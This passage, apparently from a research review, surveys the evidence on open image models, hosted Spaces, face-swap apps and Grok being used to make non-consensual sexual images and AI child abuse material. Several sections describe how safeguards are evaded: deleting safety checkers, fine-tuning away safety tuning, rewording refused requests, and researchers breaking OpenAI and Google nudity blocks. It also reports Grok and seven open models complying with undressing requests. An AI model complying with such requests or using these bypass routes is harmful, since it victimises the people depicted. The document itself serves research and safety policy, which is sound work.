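Real people are more common among models than among pictures when counted by the flag, but the reverse is true under a broader "deepfake" theme that Wei and colleagues based on tags. That theme covered 24 percent of models and 33 percent of pictures. The flag is the better guide because the theme included the tag "realistic", so it would count a lifelike portrait of an invented person.

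Hawkins and colleagues found a smaller gap in their hand-labelled set. Deepfake models accounted for 8.5 percent of downloads among Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and 21 percent among Flux variants. Their set excluded Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, which removes many of the little-used models that lower the average.

### Sexual pictures from ordinary models

Sexual content is far more common among the pictures on Civitai than among the models. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) covers 6.5 million pictures posted between October 2023 and April 2024. The share that the site rated above PG-13 rose from 55 to 73 percent in those seven months. In Wagner and Cetinic's larger collection, the share of NSFW pictures rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

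These ratings cover graphic violence as well as nudity, and most of the pictures don't show real people. Between October 2023 and April 2024, the number of pictures rated PG-13 or milder also rose, from about 180,000 to 500,000 a month, while the number with stronger ratings rose from about 220,000 to 1.35 million a month.

Wei and colleagues found that 88 percent of NSFW pictures came from models not flagged as NSFW. In 42 percent of those cases the prompt was explicit. Some of the others may have come from checkpoints that produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't call for it. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", and got mostly naked women for the first and men in professional clothes for the second. They used a single starting pattern of noise, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens. But it suggests that a user who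 downloads a popular community checkpoint may lose much of the safety built into the developer's release.

The most common phrases De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found in the prompts were "masterpiece" and "best quality". Many others described women's bodies, nudity or anime characters, and large groups covered lighting, colours, camera lenses and film styles. Users also asked for the styles of particular artists. The most popular was the digital illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose name appeared in about 1 percent of prompts at his peak. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which used the same collection, found that prompts became more alike as the community grew, so many similar pictures are not evidence of equally many separate choices.

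Civitai's users are also atypical. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues note that other services' strict rules on sexual content may drive people who want it to open models. Wei and colleagues scored prompts for NSFW content on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.286 on Civitai, compared with 0.005 on Stable Diffusion's public chat server and 0.007 on Midjourney, a closed service.

### What people pay for

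Civitai also let users offer small payments for things they wanted others to make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. LoRAs accounted for 62 percent and pictures for 30 percent, so most requests were for a reusable tool.

The researchers classified 48 percent of the requests as NSFW, and the weekly share passed 50 percent in September 2024. Another 30 percent were mainly about fictional characters. NSFW requests paid $6.00 on average, and the others paid $5.30.

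The 48 percent figure depends on a low threshold. A request counted as NSFW if its text asked for such content or if at least one of its example pictures was rated R, which includes partial nudity, or stronger. Only 17 percent of requests had an example with the strongest rating. OpenAI's moderation system flagged sexual content in the example pictures of 23 percent of the requests that had them.

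Real people were the subject of 323 requests, or 6.7 percent, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, but that number is probably too low. The researchers used a language model to find real people among requests that Civitai had rated as NSFW, but gave it only the titles and descriptions because it refused to process the most explicit pictures. They would have missed anyone who could be recognised only from a photograph. Civitai also banned requests for real people in August 2024, which gave later requesters a reason to disguise such requests.

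Requests for real people were also somewhat more concentrated than other requests, with a fifth of the requesters posting 56 percent of them. In four cases the requester claimed to want pictures of themselves or their spouse. One of them said the woman was his wife only after other users questioned his request, and neither they nor the site could check that she had agreed.

### The shares side by side

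The table gives percentages. The download shares for all of Civitai come from the averages that Wei and colleagues report. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Unit | What the study counted | Real people | Sexual or NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All Civitai models, 2023 (Wei and colleagues) | 15.5 | 9 |
| | Civitai add-ons, January 2025 (Wagner and Cetinic) | 15.3 | – |
| | Stable Diffusion LoRAs on Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | 11 | 3.3 |
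| | Flux LoRAs on Civitai (same) | 35 | 5.3 |
| | Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face (same) | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| | Flux variants on Hugging Face (same) | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Downloads | All Civitai models, 2023 (Wei and colleagues) | 6.5 | 24 |
| | Stable Diffusion LoRAs on Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| | Flux LoRAs on Civitai (same) | 21 | 12 |
| | Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face, one month (same) | 0.05 | 9.3 |
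| | Flux variants on Hugging Face, one month (same) | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| Requests | Paid requests on Civitai (Ghosh and colleagues) | 6.7 | 48 |
| Pictures | Made with flagged models, 2023 (Wei and colleagues) | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| | Rated above PG-13, April 2024 (De Rosa Palmini and colleagues) | – | 73 |
| | Rated NSFW, December 2024 (Wagner and Cetinic) | – | 80 |

Neither column measures abuse. The first includes harmless pictures of politicians and film stars, and the second is mostly legal adult content. NCII lies in the overlap, for which the studies allow four rough estimates:

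- 3.8 percent of Civitai models in 2023 had both a sexual tag and a celebrity tag.
- 1.7 percent of the models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled were both deepfake and sexual, usually because the person depicted works in pornography.
- 0.5 percent of paid requests were explicit requests for real people.
- About 0.6 percent of the posted pictures in 2023 were NSFW pictures made with real-person models, if the ten most common groups of targets are typical of the rest.

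These estimates cover what people did openly on sites that prohibited it, so the share of models that somebody has used to make NCII must be higher. It could approach 15 percent if most likeness models are used that way at least once, and it could exceed 15 percent because general sexual LoRAs can also be used to make NCII.

A low percentage can still mean many victims. Wagner and Cetinic asked three language models to identify the people depicted by the flagged models, kept only the answers on which the three largely agreed, and counted 8,243 different individuals. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former partner.

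### Searching for harmful models

Some studies count harmful models without counting the rest, so their totals don't show what share of models are harmful. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that they associate with abusive material and found more than 29,000 models. The words included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models, and the researchers acknowledge that a single term doesn't confirm a model's purpose.

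In *Monet* (unrelated to the image dataset of the same name), Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms with 99 keywords and used a language model to examine each result's title, tags, description and samples. They identified 23,947 models advertised for "harmful services". Of these, 76 percent involved sexual content and 38 percent involved infringement of intellectual property, with some models in both groups.

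The total uses a very broad definition of harm, which covers anything that at least one of seven platforms prohibits or restricts. The largest category, sexualised poses and camera angles, breaks the rules of only three of the seven. The earliest "harmful" models include a Pokémon generator and a Naruto generator, though safety researchers have used both subjects as examples of harmless customisation. The total also counts each version of a model and each copy on another platform separately.

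Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people, far fewer than the 33,804 on Civitai alone in January 2025. Their data run to May 2026, so Civitai's ban probably explains part of the difference. The keyword search may explain more of it, because a model named after an actress might not match any of the 99 keywords.

The researchers also tested whether the models produce the content they are advertised for. They gave the same harmful prompts to 170 of them and to 18 of the base models they are built on, then had another AI model rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Within their speciality, the advertised models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The small gap fits the finding that most NSFW pictures come from ordinary models. For general sexual or violent content, a specialised model adds more convenience than ability. A likeness model does add ability, because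 few base models can draw a private individual from a name.

### Sexualised children

Public repositories are a poor place to measure AI CSAM because people who make it have good reason to avoid them. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for lifelike depictions of minors. They cite Civitai, which reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM and was removing five to ten models a month.

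Two other studies found more, but with looser evidence. Wang and colleagues used models' descriptions to put 1,105 of them in a category for minors in sexual contexts. Their count doesn't separate drawn characters from realistic children.

Wagner and Cetinic recovered the training captions for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. In 5.6 percent of those models, the captions included terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors. Most of the captions came from automatic tagging programs trained on an anime site, so a single mislabelled drawing among hundreds could put a model in this group, and the uploader may never have seen the term. The finding is still worrying, because a model learns from its captions even if no one has read them.

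### Purposes that labels don't show

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models of them. An uploader could therefore keep a model on the site by choosing modest sample pictures and saying nothing about other uses. Some uploaders hinted at those uses instead. Hawkins and colleagues found one who warned that a model had "a higher chance of revealing clothing".

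Sometimes a model's maker has no abusive purpose to disclose. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), an early study of platform rules, points out that Civitai made it easy to combine a model of a real person with a pornographic one. The maker of the first may have wanted to create film posters, and the maker of the second may have wanted to depict invented characters. The abuse begins when a user combines the two, so neither model's page would reveal it.

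*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied an online community devoted to sexual fakes and traced 4,216 working links to models that its members had shared. The publishers had described only 1,451 of these models, about a third, as NSFW, so a count of NSFW labels would have missed most of the models shared in this openly abusive community. Of the NSFW models of particular people, 98.6 percent depicted female celebrities.

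Technical records are often missing as well. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 image LoRAs on one large platform. Only 21 percent came with a detailed training record. Another 45 percent listed little more than the base model, the number of training steps and one trigger word, which activates what the LoRA has learned. Platforms nevertheless depend heavily on what uploaders write, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026).

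Africa and colleagues propose inferring a LoRA's purpose from its weights. For each relevant layer, they use standard linear algebra to find the direction in which the LoRA's added matrix BA changes the output most. They join each LoRA's directions into one long list of numbers and train a simple program to classify these lists. The method doesn't need a truthful description of the LoRA or any generated pictures, which matters when the pictures might be illegal.

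They tested the idea on harmless stand-ins, LoRAs they had trained on the faces of children, young people or adults. The program told the three groups apart with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LoRAs made by strangers will be messier, and a LoRA trained on children's faces is not in itself abusive. But if the method holds up, researchers could use it to estimate what a whole repository contains without relying on tags.

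### People behind the numbers

These counts don't measure the number of users, because one user may download a model five times or download it once and make 10,000 pictures, and some downloads are copies for another platform. Hugging Face reports downloads for one month and Civitai reports all downloads since a model was posted, so we can compare the shares within each platform but not their totals. Users also choose which pictures to post, and they have the most reason to hide illegal ones.

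Wei and colleagues come closest to counting the people involved. Among 26,180 users who had shared at least three models or pictures, 73 percent had shared at least three that were NSFW, and 10 percent, or roughly 2,600 users, had shared at least three deepfakes. Deepfakes were therefore a minority interest on Civitai in 2023, but many users shared them. These figures exclude people who only download and those who trade models privately.

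The studies that report what share of community models depict real people all use data from January 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues made the one large later count, but without a total number of models to compare it with, the share since Civitai's ban is unknown.

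## What people ask of openly hosted image tools

Many people use open image models without downloading them, through web pages set up by someone else, where they upload a picture and type what they want changed. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit watchdog, published a rare record of the requests people make on such pages. About 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. The most popular pages had almost no filters, so the model's defaults were often the only safeguard.

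In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face, where users can turn a model into a "Space", a free demo that runs in the browser. The platform had about 1.5 million Spaces at the time. The researchers reviewed the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind some of them, and set up decoys to record what visitors asked for.

### Pages without filters

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter about the study from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only about 15 (3 percent) checked the finished picture in any way, and none checked the text or picture the user submitted.

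Most of the 15 used the safety checker written for Stable Diffusion. When it detects nudity, the page shows an error message instead of the picture. The checker is nearly worthless against people who run a model at home, because they can delete it in moments. It could stop many visitors to a Space, who can't change the code, but hardly any builders had installed it.

The review covered only popular Spaces and only the code inside them. Some Spaces may send requests to a company's server that has its own filter, and the language model may have missed some checks. The true share of Spaces with some protection could therefore be higher than 3 percent.

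### One plain request

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves didn't produce nudity. The researchers gave each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and the same undisguised six-word request to undress them. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

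Someone with no technical skill who tried only once would have succeeded with seven of the nine models. But the test was small, with one request to each model, so it doesn't show how reliably the seven would comply with other pictures, or whether the other two had good safety tuning or were just bad at the edit.

Visitors can also try another page. A person who picked two of the nine models at random would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that complied. If seven had refused and only two had complied, the chance would still have been 42 percent. Safety tuning by one developer does little to stop a visitor who tries a second page. It helps much more if most developers do it, just as the British piracy blocks worked only once they covered many sites.

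### A week of requests

To find out what people wanted, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which they didn't label as sexual. The Spaces recorded each request and returned a generic error message instead of a picture. In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open model from Google that can read both text and images, classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

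The published percentages are partly shares of other shares. The table converts them into shares of all requests, with approximate counts. The categories overlap.

| Request | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 789 | 73% |
| To undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting an apparent minor | 53 | 5% |
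| Involving a recognisable individual, such as a celebrity | 39 | 4% |
| Not sexual, such as removing a background | 292 | 27% |

The 61 percent is the closest figure to a measure of attempted NCII, but it is probably too high. Some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of AI-generated people, and Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the people were real.

Few of the requests involved celebrities, whereas the most popular likeness models on Civitai depicted mostly actresses, musicians and internet personalities. The technology probably explains the difference. People share LoRAs mainly of famous people, but an editing model needs only one photograph, so it works as well for a neighbour as for a film star. Editing a photograph also doesn't add a likeness model to a repository, where researchers could count it.

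The figure for minors is the most disturbing and one of the least certain. The two published examples show that the category includes both children described in words and children in uploaded pictures. Apparent age is hard to judge. If Gemma mistook the target for a minor in 2 percent of the sexual requests about adults, about 15 of the 53 labels would be wrong. It may also have missed some minors. Even if half of the labels were wrong, a few unadvertised pages would have received more than 25 requests for AI CSAM in a week.

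### Why 73 percent isn't the share for all open models

The decoys recorded the requests of people who went looking for a free editing page on Hugging Face. People can remove a background with a phone or a mainstream chatbot, but if ChatGPT refuses their request they have to look elsewhere, and openly hosted tools are an obvious place to try. These pages may therefore receive an unusually large share of the requests that closed services refuse. The decoys recorded nothing from the designers, companies and hobbyists who run open models on their own machines.

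Repeated attempts may have raised the figure further. A visitor who gets an error after a sexual request may suspect a filter and reword the request, while a visitor who wanted to restore an old photograph may decide the page is broken and leave. For privacy reasons, the researchers recorded no accounts, addresses or other identifiers, so they couldn't tell 100 people from one person who tried 100 times. If visitors with sexual requests submitted on average 2.7 times as many different versions as other visitors, only half of the visitors wanted sexual images.

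Removing duplicates deals with identical submissions but not reworded ones, and it could distort the result. If the researchers compared only the text, "remove background" from 20 different people would count once, while 20 detailed sexual requests would probably all differ and all be counted.

Classification errors matter less for the 73 percent figure for sexual requests than for the 5 percent figure, because most sexual requests are easy to recognise. Even if the classifier had wrongly marked one in ten ordinary requests as sexual, the true share would still be about 70 percent.

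News coverage has sometimes left out these distinctions. Almost three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' own decoys were sexual, but MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) attributes that figure to requests "in the biggest Hugging Face spaces". Nobody outside Hugging Face and the builders knows what people ask the biggest Spaces to do.

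### Whether the figure is a minimum

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their figure a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces handle, because they didn't market the decoys as sexual. This is reasonable for Spaces that openly advertise adult content, since they presumably attract a higher share of sexual requests. The decoys also displayed a warning against submitting personal information or pictures that visitors had no rights to, which may have put off some people who wanted to make nude images of a classmate or colleague.

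The argument is weaker for ordinary Spaces. A page that restores photographs well can build up regular users, unlike a decoy that always fails. A well-known developer's demo Space for a new model probably also attracts many people who are just curious about it. But a working Space that complies with sexual requests might also gain regular users who make them. The 73 percent could therefore be too high or too low for a typical editing Space. To find out, researchers would need logs from several working Spaces and a privacy-preserving way to count people as well as requests.

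The decoy result is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that sexual requests are a large part of what people ask of free, unmoderated editing pages, even when nothing on the page invites them.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent and all sexual content involving minors, but enforcement has been incomplete. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site that were labeled in their file names as being for pornographic images of female celebrities. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts in which users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

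AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them. The company's reply is known mainly through the Joint Economic Committee letter, which Senator Margaret Hassan sent to its chief executive two days after the report came out. According to press accounts she cites, Hugging Face admitted a "gap" in how some builders of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that the French government's commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator.

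A week after the report, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII, and ran it on Hugging Face Spaces. The prototype found apps that could. The update on the project page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), concludes that automatic detection is feasible. This doesn't directly contradict Hugging Face, because inspecting every request to more than a million differently built apps as it arrives is much harder than occasionally testing each popular image app with a harmless artificial picture. But the platform could run the occasional tests without inspecting every request, then require builders whose apps fail to add a checker, or take the apps down.

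### Face-swap apps

Phone apps, a larger commercial market, show the same lack of filters. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the Apple and Google app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They could test the 155 that worked and let users combine any face with any other picture. In each app, a researcher tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body. The tests used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, showing a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

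| Result | iPhone apps | Android apps | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

None of the 155 apps advertised this use in its store description. Some displayed a warning against explicit pictures but still made the swap. Of the 16 apps with inconsistent filters, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Reface, which has more than 100 million installs on Android, allowed one of the four swaps.

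Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference between the two systems. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, and Apple has no equivalent rule. This is plausible but untested, since the two stores also attract different developers. Even under Google's rule, most of the Android apps allowed every swap.

The audit measured what the apps allow, not what people do with them. The same caution applies to download figures. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett), a study of how platforms handle reports of NCII, cites research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, which found that the "nudify" apps its app-store searches turned up had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue. If many of those apps are also ordinary photo editors, most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity.

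Face swapping also gets around the safeguards that model developers build into the weights, because the user supplies a picture of the naked body and the app doesn't have to generate one. Filtering nudity from the training data or tuning the model not to generate it would probably make little difference. A program that checks uploaded pictures can stop the swap, and the 30 apps that blocked all four attempts show that small developers can run one.

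### Grok and other closed services

The largest known episode of this kind involved a closed service. In late December 2025 the social network X added image editing by Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, to its main interface, which let users ask Grok to undress women in pictures other people had posted. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, gives the period as 29 December to 9 January and reports that about 23,000 of the images probably depicted minors and that restrictions came only after a public outcry.

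These numbers are rough. Three million images in 12 days averages more than 10,000 an hour, but Daffalla and colleagues cite another estimate with a peak of 6,700 an hour, so the two estimates evidently count different things. The OECD summary also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, but consent can't be determined from the images alone. Even a tenth of the estimate would be 300,000 images in 12 days.

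Minors appeared in about 0.8 percent of Grok's sexualised images, compared with 6.7 percent of the sexual requests to the decoys on Hugging Face. The Grok figure counts finished images, after whatever filters xAI had in place, while the decoy figure counts unfiltered requests, so the difference doesn't show that Hugging Face attracts more offenders.

xAI controlled the model's weights and servers and could have refused the requests, but at first it let huge numbers through. Users didn't have to download the model, fine-tune it or even find a special website. Keeping the weights closed meant the company could protect people, but it was slow to do so, and they suffered as a result.

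Later events show how quickly an operator can change what all its users can do. X first put the feature behind a paywall. According to user complaints collected by PiunikaWeb (2026), Grok began to block even harmless edits in late April 2026, and within days some sexual edits worked again. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such pictures were still on Grok's website and disappeared only after journalists asked about them.

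Other closed services have stricter controls, but these don't always match what the person pictured would consent to. A rule against nudity is easier to automate than one based on consent. In October 2026 the Guardian asked several chatbots to alter pictures of people, including an AI-generated woman in a hijab. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but declined to remove a woman's dress, although Grok offered a less explicit alternative that might include underwear.

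OpenAI writes that ChatGPT Images 2.0 could, "absent safeguards", make more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones, and that it therefore uses these controls to keep such images from reaching users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same basic safeguards with some additions.

Determined people can get past these controls too. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported that security researchers had obtained nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models despite the safeguards. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, adds that newer models may be more susceptible. Getting past these safeguards is still much harder than making the plain request that worked on seven of the nine open models.

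### Filters on the page and tuning in the weights

A visitor to a Space, much like a customer of a closed service, can reword a request or go to another page, but can't retrain the model or remove a checker. Safety tuning therefore limits visitors more than it limits people who hold the weights. Cinder's tests for Black Forest Labs suggest that tuning can greatly reduce how often an editing model complies with abusive requests. If the most popular Spaces used models tuned this way, casual misusers would fail more often, even if the people who built the Spaces had given no thought to safety.

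Builders who want an undressing tool can bypass the safety tuning and leave out the safety checker, but the host can still remove the page. The host's decisions are therefore especially important for Spaces tagged as adult content, some of which offer to undress people in uploaded photographs. Euronews' *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) reports that European Union law now prohibits such tools.

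Filters on the page can also use information that safety tuning can't. They can compare the request with the uploaded photograph, detect that one account has sent 50 similar requests, or block all revealing edits of real people. An operator can fix a failing filter within hours. But an operator can also make a filter too strict, as Grok's users found when it rejected harmless edits, or leave it off because strict filtering drives customers away.

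Some visitors may respond to a strict page by running an unprotected model at home. The decoys can't show how many would, because every visitor got an error message and the researchers couldn't see who gave up and who went on to another tool.

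## What hotlines and investigators find about offenders' tools

Police agencies and hotlines, which receive and assess reports of abuse material, find that people who share AI CSAM in organised online communities mostly make it with modified open models. One of their most popular base models dates from 2022. They prefer tools that no company can monitor, even if the images are slightly worse. This evidence shows fairly clearly what the most determined offenders prefer, but not how much AI-made abuse material comes from open models.

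### A surge in videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that helped Black Forest Labs filter its training data, has legal permission to view and assess child abuse imagery. Its analysts check reports from the public and search for material themselves. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

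AI material is still a small share of the illegal material the charity handles, and its total grew far more slowly than the number of videos. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page of annual data, gives 15,036 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. The total rose by about 15 percent in 2025, while the number of still images fell by about a third. Analysts have the impression that people moved from making stills to making videos after several open video models came out that year.

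The IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The size of the increase depends on the year used for comparison, since the monthly rate was almost three times that of 2025 but less than twice that of 2024. The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so they don't show whether the number of videos kept rising.

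The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 may be partly due to a change in how analysts searched. But they found about 7,000 stills in 2024, so they would probably have found more than 13 realistic videos if these had been common. More likely, even determined offenders couldn't easily make such videos until suitable open models appeared. This supports Kamachee and colleagues' view that a careless release can do harm even when older models are already in circulation, at least if the new model can do something the old ones can't.

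### Old base models and shared add-ons

In a technical report for EU governments, Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, names Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX as the most popular base models among people who make AI CSAM on the dark web. Users there still recommend Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, to beginners and people with weaker computers. Europol bases the ranking on forum discussions and exploratory research by an INTERPOL group, and gives no usage counts.

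The continued use of a 2022 model fits the substitution argument, since later releases with better safeguards didn't remove it from anyone's computer. But FLUX also became popular very quickly, so the old models evidently didn't satisfy everyone. Europol considers improvements in open base models the main reason AI CSAM has developed so fast.

Offenders rarely use these models as released. Europol states that fine-tuned versions, not the base models, are suitable for making AI CSAM. This agrees with the laboratory finding that fine-tuning can overcome both filtering and safety tuning. It also suggests that offenders find the original models inconvenient enough to want alternatives.

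Most offenders don't have to fine-tune models themselves. According to Europol, retraining a whole model like Stable Diffusion XL or FLUX takes hardware that most can't afford, so they rely on LoRAs and on variants that more skilled offenders share. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a forum where 202 custom models were available. Some reproduced the faces of known abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young athletes, while others specialised in bodies or sexual acts. The IWF has also documented free LoRAs that offenders trained on abuse images of a girl who is now in her twenties.

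A small number of skilled people therefore supply many others. The model makers take requests and teach beginners. One forum devoted to AI CSAM had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, though Europol notes that some users may have more than one account. Some account holders may never have made a picture. The IWF says some offenders' methods take months to master, but it also warns of applications that need almost no skill. A base model's safeguards would have to stop the most skilled members of such a community, because everyone else can use their work.

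### Control and anonymity

The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run privately and without moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders advise one another against cloud services, and some forums ban members who try to use them. Members worry that companies will keep their data and that the police could trace it to them. Europol found a similar rule on the forum with 165,000 accounts.

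These offenders give up some quality for this protection. The IWF cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial ones, though the gap is narrowing. A determined adversary weighs this protection against how capable a model is and how quickly it can be misused.

The earlier formula for an adversary's cost, preparation time plus generation time, should therefore also include the risk of being caught:

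cost = the minimum, over all available models, of t1 + t2·Q_α + ρ·Q_α

Here ρ is the time the adversary would give up to avoid the risk from one attempt. It is close to zero on a private computer, but on a hosted service it may be much longer than the few seconds it takes to generate a picture.

Suppose an adversary would rather work for an hour than leave one abusive prompt in a company's records, and that safety tuning raises the number of attempts needed from 5 to 119, as in the earlier invented example. The tuning adds about ten minutes of work on a private computer, but on a hosted service it adds a risk the adversary considers as bad as 114 hours of work. Tuning can therefore be a much stronger deterrent on a company's servers than in a downloaded model, because every failed attempt on those servers may become evidence.

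This works only if the company keeps records and reports abuse. Offenders have some reason to worry, since the police have arrested several people for making AI CSAM with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, according to Techdirt. US companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to the police. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists xAI among the companies more than half of whose reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC saw significant improvement from xAI in early 2026.

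Forum members' preferences also don't represent everyone who makes AI CSAM. Some of the people who make it don't think about being traced, or don't think of themselves as offenders. The IWF cites a case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward as victims of nudifier apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped make or share the pictures. In South Korea, more than 80 percent of the people arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 were teenagers. These people are more like casual misusers than like the forum members who train their own models.

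The harm from such cases may be growing. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of images the children believed someone had faked or altered, according to InternetUA. It received 397 in all of 2025. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders were people in the children's lives.

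### More than 500 models

In October 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation into the use of open models to make AI CSAM. In it, Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety researcher who has worked at Thorn, estimated that offenders use more than 500 open-source models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier (Tangermann, 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*). She also told Bloomberg that running a model privately gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety".

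Tangermann doesn't define what the estimate counts as a model. If it counts only base models, fewer than a dozen in 2024 is plausible, but 500 in 2026 seems far too many, since Europol's report names only four. If it includes checkpoints and LoRAs, 500 is plausible, because a single forum offered 202, but fewer than a dozen in 2024 would be surprisingly low. Thorn's *2025 impact report* mentions that companies in one of its safety programmes had removed, within a year, hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery.

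Portnoff may have counted only models that specialists had identified, so better detection may explain part of the increase. The estimate is good evidence that offenders have many modified open models to choose from, but weaker evidence that the number grew fortyfold. It doesn't show how many people use the models or how many pictures they make.

Specialists have had trouble identifying such models because US law prohibits making AI CSAM even for a test. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes how Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with Thorn to develop a test that produces no images. They feed random numbers into a model and record how a LoRA changes the signals at several points inside the network. The average of these changes indicates what the LoRA is for.

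In tests on variants of three types of model, the method correctly identified all the LoRAs specialised for AI CSAM. It resembles the method of Africa and colleagues, which uses the LoRA's weights directly. If hosting platforms and police used such a test routinely, they could count abusive LoRAs the same way each year, though they still wouldn't know how often people used each one.

### What the 1.5 million US reports contain

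US companies must report suspected child abuse material on their services to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which also takes reports from the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About three-quarters of the 2025 reports concern material that companies found in training data, so the figure is not a count of AI-generated images.

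| What the 2025 reports concern | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file and adding a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
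| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |

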